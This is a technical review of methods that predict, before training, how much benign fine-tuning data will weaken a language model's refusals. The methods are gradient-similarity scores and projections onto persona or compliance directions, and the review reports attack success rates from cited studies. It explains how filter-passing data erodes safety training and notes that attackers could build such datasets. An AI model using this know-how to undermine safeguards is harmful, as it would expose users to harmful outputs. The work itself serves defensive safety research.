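# Gradient similarity and persona-vector projection as predictors of safety loss from fine-tuning data

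## How harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals

Benign fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-trained language model on data with no harmful content. Developers do it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering legal questions or summarizing notes. It can also make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. Some harmless datasets weaken refusals much more than others, and two families of scores are meant to predict which ones will before training. One compares the gradients of training examples with those of harmful examples. The other measures how far the model's activations on the training responses lie along a direction that represents a trait such as evil or compliance.

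### Training, gradients and activations

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these by training the model on vast amounts of text. They then train it further on example answers and human preferences so that it follows instructions but refuses dangerous ones.

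Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on pairs of a prompt *x* and a desired response *y*. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts those responses. In the standard form, which Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, write out, it is the average negative log-probability of the response's *N* tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

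Here θ stands for the model's weights. No term in the formula concerns safety, so if the weight change that best fits the model to a set of cooking answers also makes refusals less likely, training will still make that change.

The gradient of the loss lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η scales the step. Each example has its own gradient, so we can compute before training which way it would move the weights.

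Full-parameter fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix *W*, it trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product *BA*, which has low rank *r*, to *W*. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of the parameters.

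An activation is the vector of intermediate values that a model computes at a given layer and token while processing a text, so it changes from one text to the next, while the weights stay fixed. Subtracting the average activation over one group of texts from the average over another gives a direction in activation space, and projecting a new activation onto that direction gives a single number. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones, at many layers and token positions. From these candidates, they keep the direction that works best at suppressing refusals of harmful prompts when deleted and producing refusals of harmless prompts when added.

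### From the first experiments to newer models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first raised this question in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

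| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ between datasets because each came with its own system prompt (the instruction placed before a conversation). Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes of the drop in safety: the model forgets its earlier safety training, and being helpful is in tension with being harmless. On Alpaca, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the drop worse.

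Those figures come from two models that are now several generations old, but later open models can also lose their refusals, and with far less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of two models from 2024 on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes. They then tested the models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

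The Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% in the same run, so some of the lost safety may reflect a general decline in ability. Such a decline can't fully explain the loss, because Qwen lost fewer than five points on MMLU. The training method mattered at least as much as the model. With LoRA on the same 100 examples, the rates were 2.4% and 4.5%, below where they started. LoRA protected the models less as the amount of data grew. At 5,000 examples, the Llama model's rate was 44.8%, while Qwen's was only 9.1%.

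Fine-tuning on harmless data can also leave a model's safety unchanged or improve it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen3 models with LoRA and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts, using Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Training on grade-school mathematics problems lowered Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 8.5%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's slightly, from 5.1% to 6.9%. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained another version of Qwen3-4B on ordinary examples from a cleaned copy of Alpaca. On three benchmarks, its average harm score after training was between 1.00 and 1.12, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. Because the effect varies, a useful predictor cannot simply assume that fine-tuning reduces safety.

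### Why content filters do not solve it

Companies that offer fine-tuning already screen customers' data for harmful content, but Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 openly harmful instructions. A better classifier could catch more of them, as their GPT-4 judge did when it caught all 100. It would not help with harmless data, because the examples contain nothing objectionable. When Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard on the cleaned Alpaca data, it flagged 0.6% of the examples. It flagged none of the 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier study had picked out as especially damaging. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also describes such examples as hard to keep out because toxicity detectors don't flag them.

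A classifier's scores may still carry some information about examples it doesn't flag. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by the probability of harm that Llama Guard assigned to them, and trained models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples. In all 18 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the result was less safe than training on 1,000 random examples. But low scores did not reliably identify safe data. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated least harmful, it gave harmful answers to 66.75% of the requests in DirectHarm4, a benchmark of direct harmful requests, compared with 37% after training on random data.

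### The prediction problem

The task is to take a dataset and a model and compute, before any training, a score that forecasts how safe the model will be afterwards. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, posed it as a question about the inside of a dataset: is there a subset of the harmless examples that does most of the damage, and what do its members look like? An answer would let a developer drop or replace those examples and keep the rest. (It would also help an attacker assemble a dataset that passes every filter, a risk that Qi and colleagues had already raised.)

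Ranking whole datasets is a different task, which matters to a developer choosing between two datasets who wants to know which will weaken the model's refusals more. The differences can be very large. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA separately on 10,000 random examples from Alpaca and 10,000 from Dolly. On DirectHarm4, with Llama Guard as judge, the original model gave harmful answers to 12.75% of requests, the model trained on Alpaca to 23.75%, and the model trained on Dolly to 79%.

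A score that ranks examples correctly within Alpaca might still be too high for all of Dolly for an irrelevant reason, such as the typical length of an answer. Another score might separate the two datasets on average but be useless for choosing examples within either. A useful forecast also has to take the model into account, because the same Alpaca sample that did modest damage to Llama-3-8B took the closely related Llama-3.1-8B from 11% to 61.75%.

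### Refusal loss and trait shift

"Less safe" covers two outcomes of fine-tuning. Refusal loss is a rise in the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Trait shift is a rise in how strongly its answers show a trait such as evil or sycophancy, usually as scored by another model.

Refusal loss can occur separately from shifts in sycophancy or malice. Suppose that fine-tuning makes one model flatter its users, so that it praises a hopeless business plan and agrees that 17 is an even number. It may still refuse to explain how to build a bomb, exactly as before. Suppose that another model, after training on encyclopedia-style answers, explains how to build a bomb in the same neutral tone that it uses for photosynthesis. It may still correct its users' mistakes and express no ill will toward anyone.

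Qi et al. and Guo et al. counted how often models answered harmful requests but did not score character traits. Their results are therefore evidence only about refusal loss, and a score that predicts them may not predict changes in a model's character traits.

### How researchers measure success

The usual measure of refusal loss is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. (The word "attack" is a leftover from security research; nobody need be attacking anything.) For a set *H* of harmful requests,

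$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{100\%}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge labels the model's answer to } x \text{ as harmful}]$$

Both the set and the judge affect the result. After training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples, He and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.3% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase, and 65.8% when GPT-3.5 judged the content. An answer can lack a refusal phrase and still contain nothing dangerous. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, compared a refusal detector with Llama Guard on 91,090 answers and found 9,653 disagreements. In 92% of these, the detector found no refusal but Llama Guard judged the answer safe.

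An attack success rate (ASR) means very little without its benchmark and judge. Judges can mislabel broken output. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recorded a rise in harmful answers from 27.0% to 48.7% after training Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions. But models trained on that task often replied to safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard labeled many such replies unsafe. The benchmark can even change whether a model appears more or less safe after training. Their Llama-3.1-8B model trained on mathematics was safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another.

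Testing a score requires comparing attack success rates (ASRs) across models. In a ranking test, researchers train separate models on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring examples and compare their safety, ideally with a third model trained on random examples. In a removal test, they delete the highest-scoring examples, train on the rest, and measure how much of the safety loss disappears.

The two tests can give very different impressions of the same score. Zhang and colleagues tested their own projection score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Dolly. In the ranking test, fine-tuning on the top 1,000 examples gave an ASR of 91% on DirectHarm4, compared with 2% for the bottom 1,000. In the removal test, deleting the top fifth of 10,000 examples lowered the ASR from 79% to 60%. The model's ASR before fine-tuning was 12.75%, so removal undid only about 29% of the increase. The ranking test compares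 only the extremes, while the removal test leaves 8,000 examples in the training data, and these may be enough to keep the ASR high even if each is only moderately damaging.

Some studies skip the retraining and report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calculating it requires labels for which examples are positive, and harmless training examples aren't labeled with the damage they will do. AUC also stays the same when all scores shift together. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it after harmful fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals. Across 72 such comparisons, the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.995, but with the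 original cut-off, the classifier's accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of them.

Correlation measures how closely a score and an outcome rise together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's version measures how closely they follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rank order. What a correlation shows depends on which outcome the study used. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between their projection score and GPT-4's rating of how compliant the responses in each dataset are. This supports the claim that the score tracks compliance in the data, but it doesn't test whether the score predicts ASR after training, which would require fine-tuning and testing a separate model for each dataset.

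## Scoring training data by its gradients

Fine-tuning on an example moves a model's weights against that example's gradient. If a harmless example has nearly the same gradient as a harmful answer, training on either one should move the weights in nearly the same direction. Gradient similarity measures how closely the two gradients align.

### From one training step to a score

Let *z* be a training example and *z′* a harmful request with a harmful answer, and write ℓ(*z*; θ) for the loss on *z* when the model has weights θ. For a small change in the weights, a first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss on *z′* as a straight line:

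$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

One step of gradient descent on *z* changes the weights by θ′ − θ = −η∇ℓ(*z*; θ), where η is the learning rate. Substituting this into the expansion gives

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta),\, \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

The left side is the fall in the loss on the harmful answer. The angle brackets on the right denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. A step on *z* makes the harmful answer more likely if the inner product is positive and less likely if it is negative.

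*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this estimate to explain the predictions of trained networks. Its method, TracIn, sums the estimate over every training step that used *z*, recomputing the gradients each time. In a test on a 240,000-parameter classifier of handwritten digits, the estimated change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

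He and colleagues keep only the first term of TracIn's sum, with both gradients taken at the model's starting weights. This lets them score data without fine-tuning a model, but the score uses one step to approximate the whole fine-tuning run.

### What the estimate leaves out

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained on 100 examples for five passes in batches of 20, which makes 25 steps. The gradients change after the first step because the weights have changed. Each step also follows the average gradient of its batch, so the other 19 examples can reinforce or cancel each example's effect. When He and colleagues trained on the top-scoring examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a batch size of 50 did much less damage than 10 or 20. They suggest that small batches are better suited to a score based on individual gradients. However, larger batches also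 mean fewer steps over the same data, which could also explain the result.

A gradient measured at the first step can miss safety damage that develops later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) show this theoretically in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They consider a task whose gradient is at first perpendicular to the few weight directions on which safe behavior most depends. A first-order estimate therefore predicts no loss of safety, but the curvature of the task's loss can turn later gradients toward those directions. They prove that when this happens, the weights' displacement along those directions grows at least in proportion to *t*², where *t* is the training time. The damage grows with the square of the displacement, so it grows at least in proportion to *t*⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

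The proof covers only early training and assumes that the original model is already optimal at the safe behavior in question. It shows that a low score can't guarantee safety, but not how often low-scoring data reduces safety. Guo and colleagues found similar safety losses from high-scoring, low-scoring and random examples, so data can reduce safety without closely matching harmful gradients.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but most language-model training uses the Adam optimizer. Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient using running averages from earlier steps, so the weights don't move exactly against the gradient. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing training data that teach a particular skill, replaces the training example's gradient with Adam's update. It takes the running averages from a short warm-up run on 5% of the data. He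 and colleagues adapted their score from LESS but left out the Adam correction and the warm-up.

Finally, the estimate concerns the loss on one harmful answer, but whether the model stops refusing depends on what it actually writes. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer's opening words rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the model refuses in nearly all other cases. The loss on the harmful answer falls steeply, but the attack success rate barely changes. A better score would compare the probability of the harmful answer with that of the competing refusal.

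### The two-anchor gradient score

He and colleagues make that comparison with two small sets of anchor examples. Their procedure, which later papers call Bi-Anchoring, runs as follows:

1. Take 10 harmful requests with harmful answers, all about illegal activities, from the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used. These are the harmful anchors.
2. Pair the same 10 requests with safe answers from an aligned model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of these safe anchors refuse in nearly identical words, and others explain in varied ways why the model won't help.
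3. Compute the gradient of every anchor and every candidate training example, counting the loss on only the first 10 tokens of the response.
4. Normalize the gradients, which means scaling each to length 1.
5. Average the gradients within each anchor set, and score each candidate *z* by its similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the safe average:

$$s(z) = \langle g(z),\, \bar g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z),\, \bar g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

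The candidates with the highest scores are the ones that should weaken refusals most.

He and colleagues use only the first 10 tokens because the opening of a response usually settles whether the model is refusing. Zhang and colleagues object that in long responses the damaging part may come later. The score is more sensitive to the number of anchors than to the number of tokens. He and colleagues trained on the top 100 examples and measured the attack success rate on 520 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, with GPT-3.5 as judge. Using five tokens instead of 10 lowered the rate from 54.8% to 44.8%, while using five harmful anchors instead of 10 lowered it to 17.1%.

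Normalizing the gradients corrects a bias toward short responses. The loss is an average over tokens, and Xia and colleagues found that longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so raw inner products favor short examples whatever their content. Once both gradients have length 1, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, which depends only on direction. However, the score no longer estimates how much the loss will change. An example that the model already predicts almost perfectly counts as much as one that would change the weights a lot.

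Subtracting the safe anchor removes what the gradients of harmful answers and refusals have in common. Both respond to the same requests, in the same language and often about the same subject, so their gradients can overlap heavily. A candidate can resemble the harmful anchor just by sharing this overlap. When the score is written as a single inner product, s(*z*) = ⟨g(*z*), ḡ<sub>harm</sub> − ḡ<sub>safe</sub>⟩, any component present equally in both anchors cancels.

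The subtraction also has a meaning in terms of probabilities. The loss is a negative log-probability, so before normalization, the Taylor estimate for one step on *z* becomes

$$\eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(z),\, \nabla\ell_{\text{harm}} - \nabla\ell_{\text{safe}}\rangle \approx \Delta\log p(\text{harmful answer}) - \Delta\log p(\text{safe answer})$$

with the log-probabilities averaged over tokens. This is the shift in the balance between answering and refusing, which is closer to what the attack success rate measures.

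An example shows how much the second anchor can matter. Suppose gradients had only two coordinates, with the harmful anchor at (0.8, 0.6) and the safe anchor at (0.6, 0.8). Candidate A has the gradient (1, 0), and candidate B has (0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1.

| Candidate | Similarity to harmful anchor | Similarity to safe anchor | Two-anchor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
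| B: (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.04 |

Training on A moves the model toward giving the harmful answer. B's gradient is identical to the safe anchor's. Training on B makes both the harmful answer and the refusal more likely, but it increases the refusal's likelihood more, so the model moves slightly toward refusing. The two-anchor score correctly ranks A as more dangerous, while harmful similarity alone ranks B first.

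Real gradients have millions or billions of coordinates, and the similarities are much smaller. He and colleagues report an average cosine with harmful gradients of 0.05 for examples in list format and about −0.04 for random examples. The ranking therefore depends on small differences between gradients that are almost perpendicular to the anchors. When He and colleagues left out the safe anchor, the lowest-ranked examples reduced safety at least as much as the highest-ranked ones, and they could only speculate about why.

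### Comparing gradients only where safety is at stake

A gradient over all of a model's weights includes many weights that may have little to do with refusing. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) compare gradients only on a subset that they call safety-critical parameters. They designed the method to detect harmful prompts, and Zhang and colleagues later adapted it to rank training data.

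To find these parameters, Xie and colleagues start with just four prompts. Two are unsafe, such as a request for fake news about China, and two are safe, such as a request for a cake recipe. They pair each prompt with the one-word answer "Sure" and compute the gradient. They then cut the gradient of every weight matrix into its rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each slice *k*, the average over the two unsafe prompts serves as a reference *r<sub>k</sub>*, and the method computes a gap:

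$$\text{gap}_k = \underset{\text{unsafe}}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(g_k, r_k) - \underset{\text{safe}}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(g_k, r_k)$$

The safety-critical parameters are the slices with a gap above 1, which make up 11.78% of the rows and 3.53% of the columns. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the safe prompts' gradients on these slices must point, on average, away from the unsafe reference. To test a new prompt, Xie and colleagues pair it with "Sure", compute the cosine between its gradient and the reference on each of these slices, and average the results. They classify the prompt as unsafe if the average is above 0.25.

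Four prompts are very few for choosing among 2.5 million slices. Each unsafe prompt also supplies half of the reference it is compared with, so some similarity is guaranteed. (Two perpendicular gradients of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average.) Some slices probably pass the test by chance, but the selection still raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.633 to 0.755 on new prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts. A perfect detector scores 1 on this measure, and a random one scores the share of prompts that are unsafe.

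The answer "Sure" matters because a safety-trained model is unlikely to give it to a harmful request. Training that makes "Sure" more likely would have to undo the refusal, so the gradient should be concentrated on the weights that produce refusals. This reasoning doesn't apply to a request for a cake recipe, which the model wouldn't refuse.

Xie and colleagues tested this explanation on XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so a random detector would score about 0.44. The method scored 0.936 with "Sure" and 0.914 with "I'm sorry", but only 0.687 with the neutral opening "I". Apparently the answer has to commit the model to either complying or refusing, and both work about equally well. When they used the version of Llama-2 without safety training, the score with "Sure" fell to 0.574. This suggests that the method detects the effects of safety training on the model,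 not just dangerous words in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues rank training data by pairing each example with "Sure" and sorting the examples by their similarity to the unsafe reference. The method suits this task less well than its original one. In the original method, the gradient depends only on the prompt and the word "Sure". If that is still true here, a one-line answer and a ten-step list written for the same prompt get the same score, even though fine-tuning would train the model on the response.

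*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes *GradSafe* as a detector, arguing that cosine similarity has a "directional bias" that can cause errors. It proposes a similarity measure that ignores sign. Ignoring sign may work for detecting unsafe prompts, but it would be a poor choice for predicting the effect of training, because the sign in the Taylor estimate determines whether a step makes the harmful answer more or less likely.

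### Scoring a million examples

The main practical drawback of gradient scores is the computing time and storage they need. Zhang and colleagues ranked 10,000 Alpaca examples for Llama-3-8B on a single Nvidia L40 GPU, which took 3.5 hours with the two-anchor score and 6.5 hours with GradSafe. At the two-anchor score's speed, ranking a million examples would take about two weeks. Gradients also take a lot of storage, since the full gradient of one example has as many numbers as the model has weights.

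*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing a model's behavior to its training data and scales it to a model with 70 billion parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this method into SimpleLoRIF, which needs far fewer computing resources.

SimpleLoRIF first compresses the gradient by random projection. In a linear layer, the gradient is a matrix built from two sets of vectors, with one of each per token: the activations *X* that enter the layer, and the gradients *δY* of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. SimpleLoRIF multiplies both by fixed random matrices that shrink each vector to 32 numbers, and then combines them:

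$$M = (\delta Y\, P_{\text{out}})^{\top} (X\, P_{\text{in}})$$

The result is a 32 × 32 matrix (1,024 numbers), and the computer never has to build the full gradient. Random projection preserves inner products on average, so similar gradients tend to stay similar.

The next step is to approximate *M* by a rank-1 matrix, the product *uv*<sup>⊤</sup> of two vectors with 32 numbers each. This reduces storage to 64 numbers per layer. The similarity of two examples then needs only short inner products, summed over the layers ℓ:

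$$s(z, z') = \sum_{\ell} \big(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(z')\big)\big(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(z')\big)$$

A rank-1 matrix discards part of the gradient, but Li and colleagues found that, for the same storage, a larger projection improved their results more than a higher rank did.

Most of the remaining computation goes into the gradients. They are computed backward from the model's output, so Reddy and colleagues stop after the last four transformer blocks (repeated groups of layers). They chose four by testing whether gradient similarity could identify the mathematics problems that a model newly solved after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight added little. These values are modest, since chance is 0.5, and a test on mathematics doesn't establish that four blocks are enough for predicting refusal loss.

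LoRIF also corrects its scores for the curvature of the loss, as influence functions do. SimpleLoRIF drops this correction, on the grounds that ranking examples doesn't require accurate estimates of their effects. But the correction can change the ranking as well as the size of the scores, so needing only a ranking isn't enough reason to drop it.

With these savings, Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100 GPUs. That is about 115,000 examples per GPU-hour, compared with about 2,900 for the two-anchor score in Zhang and colleagues' test. Some of this forty-fold difference comes from Reddy and colleagues' more powerful GPUs and smaller model. They computed the gradients with Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth the size of Llama-3-8B.

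They also score the whole response instead of its first 10 tokens, and they replace the 10 harmful anchors with 43,469 unsafe answers from a public dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. They group these answers into clusters and compare each training example with the clusters' average gradients. Because they use no safe anchor, this score would wrongly rank B ahead of A in the two-coordinate example above. Even so, models trained on SafeTulu, their name for Tulu 3 with the top-scoring fifth removed, were safer than models trained on all of Tulu 3.

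## Scoring training data by projection onto a trait direction

A projection score measures how far the model's activations lie along a trait direction as it reads the response in a training example. Training on responses that lie far along the direction for sycophancy, for example, is expected to make the model more sycophantic. Computing the score takes only a forward pass, whereas a gradient score also requires a backward pass for every example.

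### Extracting a persona vector

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Their main result, as described in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), is that these vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. This result is about changes in traits, so it leaves open whether the same vectors predict how much a model's refusal behavior weakens.

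Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the extraction procedure. For the evil trait, it works like this:

1. Write instructions that tell the model to be evil, in five different phrasings, and opposite instructions that tell it to be harmless.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under each instruction. One question asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. An evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.
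3. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it shows the intended behavior and whether it is coherent. Discard answers that score too low on either. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a cut-off of 50 for both.
4. At a chosen layer, average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer. Then subtract the mean for the harmless answers from the mean for the evil ones.

Let *a*(*x*, *y*) be the average activation over the tokens of response *y* when the model reads it after prompt *x*. If *D*<sup>+</sup> and *D*<sup>−</sup> are the two sets of answers, the persona vector is

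$$v = \underset{(x,y)\in D^+}{\text{mean}}\, a(x,y) \;-\; \underset{(x,y)\in D^-}{\text{mean}}\, a(x,y)$$

Both sets answer the same questions, so most of what they share cancels. Any consistent difference besides the trait remains in the vector, so if the evil answers also tend to be shorter, the "evil" direction will partly represent brevity.

Researchers usually check a persona vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes and seeing whether the trait gets stronger. This test is too lenient for a vector that will rank training data, because two vectors can both steer a model toward a trait such as evil but rank training examples differently on that trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from very early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, although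 the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. If activations varied equally in every direction, the scores from two vectors this dissimilar would have a correlation of only about 0.3.

Safety training can also make extraction fail. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refused to write the evil answers, which left *D*<sup>+</sup> empty. They had to take the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model.

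### Subtracting the model's own response

The projection difference compares a training response *y* with the response *ŷ* that the model itself gives to the same prompt before fine-tuning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write it as

$$\text{PD}(x,y) = v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,\hat y)\big]$$

A positive score means the training response lies further along the trait direction than the model's own response. The score subtracts the projection of the model's own response because training a model on what it would have said anyway should change it very little.

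Kowal and colleagues also test a cheaper score, Vector Filter, which leaves out the model's own response:

$$\text{VF}(x,y) = v\cdot a(x,y)$$

Suppose we score two training examples with an evil vector. One is a speech for a pantomime villain, and the other is a contemptuous answer to a question about boiling eggs. The projections might be as follows:

| Example | Training response (Vector Filter) | Model's own response | Projection difference |
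|---|---|---|---|
| Villain's speech | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Contemptuous answer about eggs | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

The projection difference correctly ranks the answer about eggs as more dangerous than the villain's speech, because the training response about eggs is far more hostile than the model's own. The model already writes villains' speeches like this one when asked, so training on the speech would teach it little. Vector Filter ranks the speech as more dangerous because it sounds more evil.

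The two scores can rank examples differently only when the examples have different prompts. For a single prompt, the model's own response is the same whichever training response we score, so subtracting its projection shifts every score by the same amount. The subtraction matters most in datasets with varied prompts, where some requests call for darker or more flattering answers than others.

The subtraction takes time because the model must write a response to every prompt, one token at a time. On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 57 seconds for Vector Filter and 142 seconds for the projection difference. Influence functions, a gradient method explained below, took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the curvature of the loss. The slower of the two projection scores was not always better in their experiments.

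### The compliance-shift score

Zhang and colleagues designed DataShield, their projection method, specifically to predict refusal loss. It uses a compliance direction instead of a persona vector. They take 100 openly harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and compute

$$v_{\text{comply}} = \text{mean}\; a(x, y_{\text{accept}}) - \text{mean}\; a(x, y_{\text{refuse}})$$

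The requests come from the same set of 100 that He and colleagues used for their harmful anchors. Both methods contrast harmful answers with refusals, but He and colleagues compare gradients, while projection compares activations. The model only reads the harmful answers, so the method still works on a model that would refuse to write them.

DataShield chooses the layer automatically. At each layer *k*, it projects the activations at the last token of every harmful answer and refusal onto that layer's compliance direction. It then calculates how much of the variation in these projections comes from the difference between the two groups:

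$$\text{CAS}(k) = \frac{B_k}{B_k + W_k}$$

Here *B<sub>k</sub>* is the variation between the group averages, and *W<sub>k</sub>* is the variation within the groups. The value is 1 if the groups separate perfectly and 0 if their averages are the same. Zhang and colleagues use the layer with the highest value, which was layer 14 in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B. This avoids manual tuning, but the layer that best separates harmful answers from refusals may not best predict the effect of training on recipes.

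The compliance-shift score is the projection difference along this direction, after scaling the direction to length 1:

$$\text{CSS}(x,y) = \big[a(x,y) - a(x,\hat y)\big]\cdot \frac{v_{\text{comply}}}{\lVert v_{\text{comply}}\rVert}$$

In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace *a*(*x*, *ŷ*) with the activation at the last token of the prompt, so they don't have to generate the model's own response. With this shortcut, they ranked 10,000 Alpaca examples in half an hour, a seventh of the time the two-anchor gradient score took.

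The activation at that token contains information about how the model is about to respond, but it isn't an average over a whole response. The shortcut subtracts the same amount from every response to a given prompt, so it can only change how responses to different prompts rank against each other, which matters when filtering a dataset.

Zhang and colleagues support the shortcut by showing that their score correlates highly with GPT-4's ratings of compliance. However, they calculated the correlation from the averages of groups of accepting and refusing responses. For Alpaca and Dolly, these responses were stock phrases such as "I cannot comply with that", not the answers in the datasets. The correlation shows that the score distinguishes acceptance from refusal, but not that the shortcut ranks ordinary training examples in the same order as the full score.

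Harmless data usually contains nothing to refuse. If the question is how to boil an egg, both the training response and the model's own response will answer it, so any difference in their scores must come from something other than compliance versus refusal. It might come from length, directness or some other feature that distinguishes the 100 harmful answers from the refusals. The score may still predict refusal loss, but for a different reason than its name suggests.

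### Compliance is not evil or sycophancy

Zhang and colleagues find the compliance direction by comparing answers to harmful requests with refusals, whereas researchers find the evil direction by comparing malicious answers with kind ones. Advice to keep the neighbor's cash and advice to return it both answer the question. A sycophancy vector similarly comes from comparing flattering or overly agreeable answers with more independent ones, and neither kind has to be a refusal.

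In Zhang and colleagues' 100 pairs, only the compliant responses contain harmful content, so the compliance direction could partly represent harmfulness. To test this, they paired harmless Alpaca prompts with both acceptances and refusals. The compliance direction also separated these acceptances from the refusals, which suggests that it tracks whether the model complies. They compared the compliance direction with a direction for how harmful the request is, but not with an evil or sycophancy vector.

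In practice, too, training can shift a trait without much loss of refusal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on sycophantic answers. The model's sycophancy score after training was at least 89%, but its attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was only 8.2% as measured by the benchmark's own classifier, so the rate can't have risen by more than 8.2 percentage points. Training the same model on hallucinated answers instead gave a rate of 61.0%.

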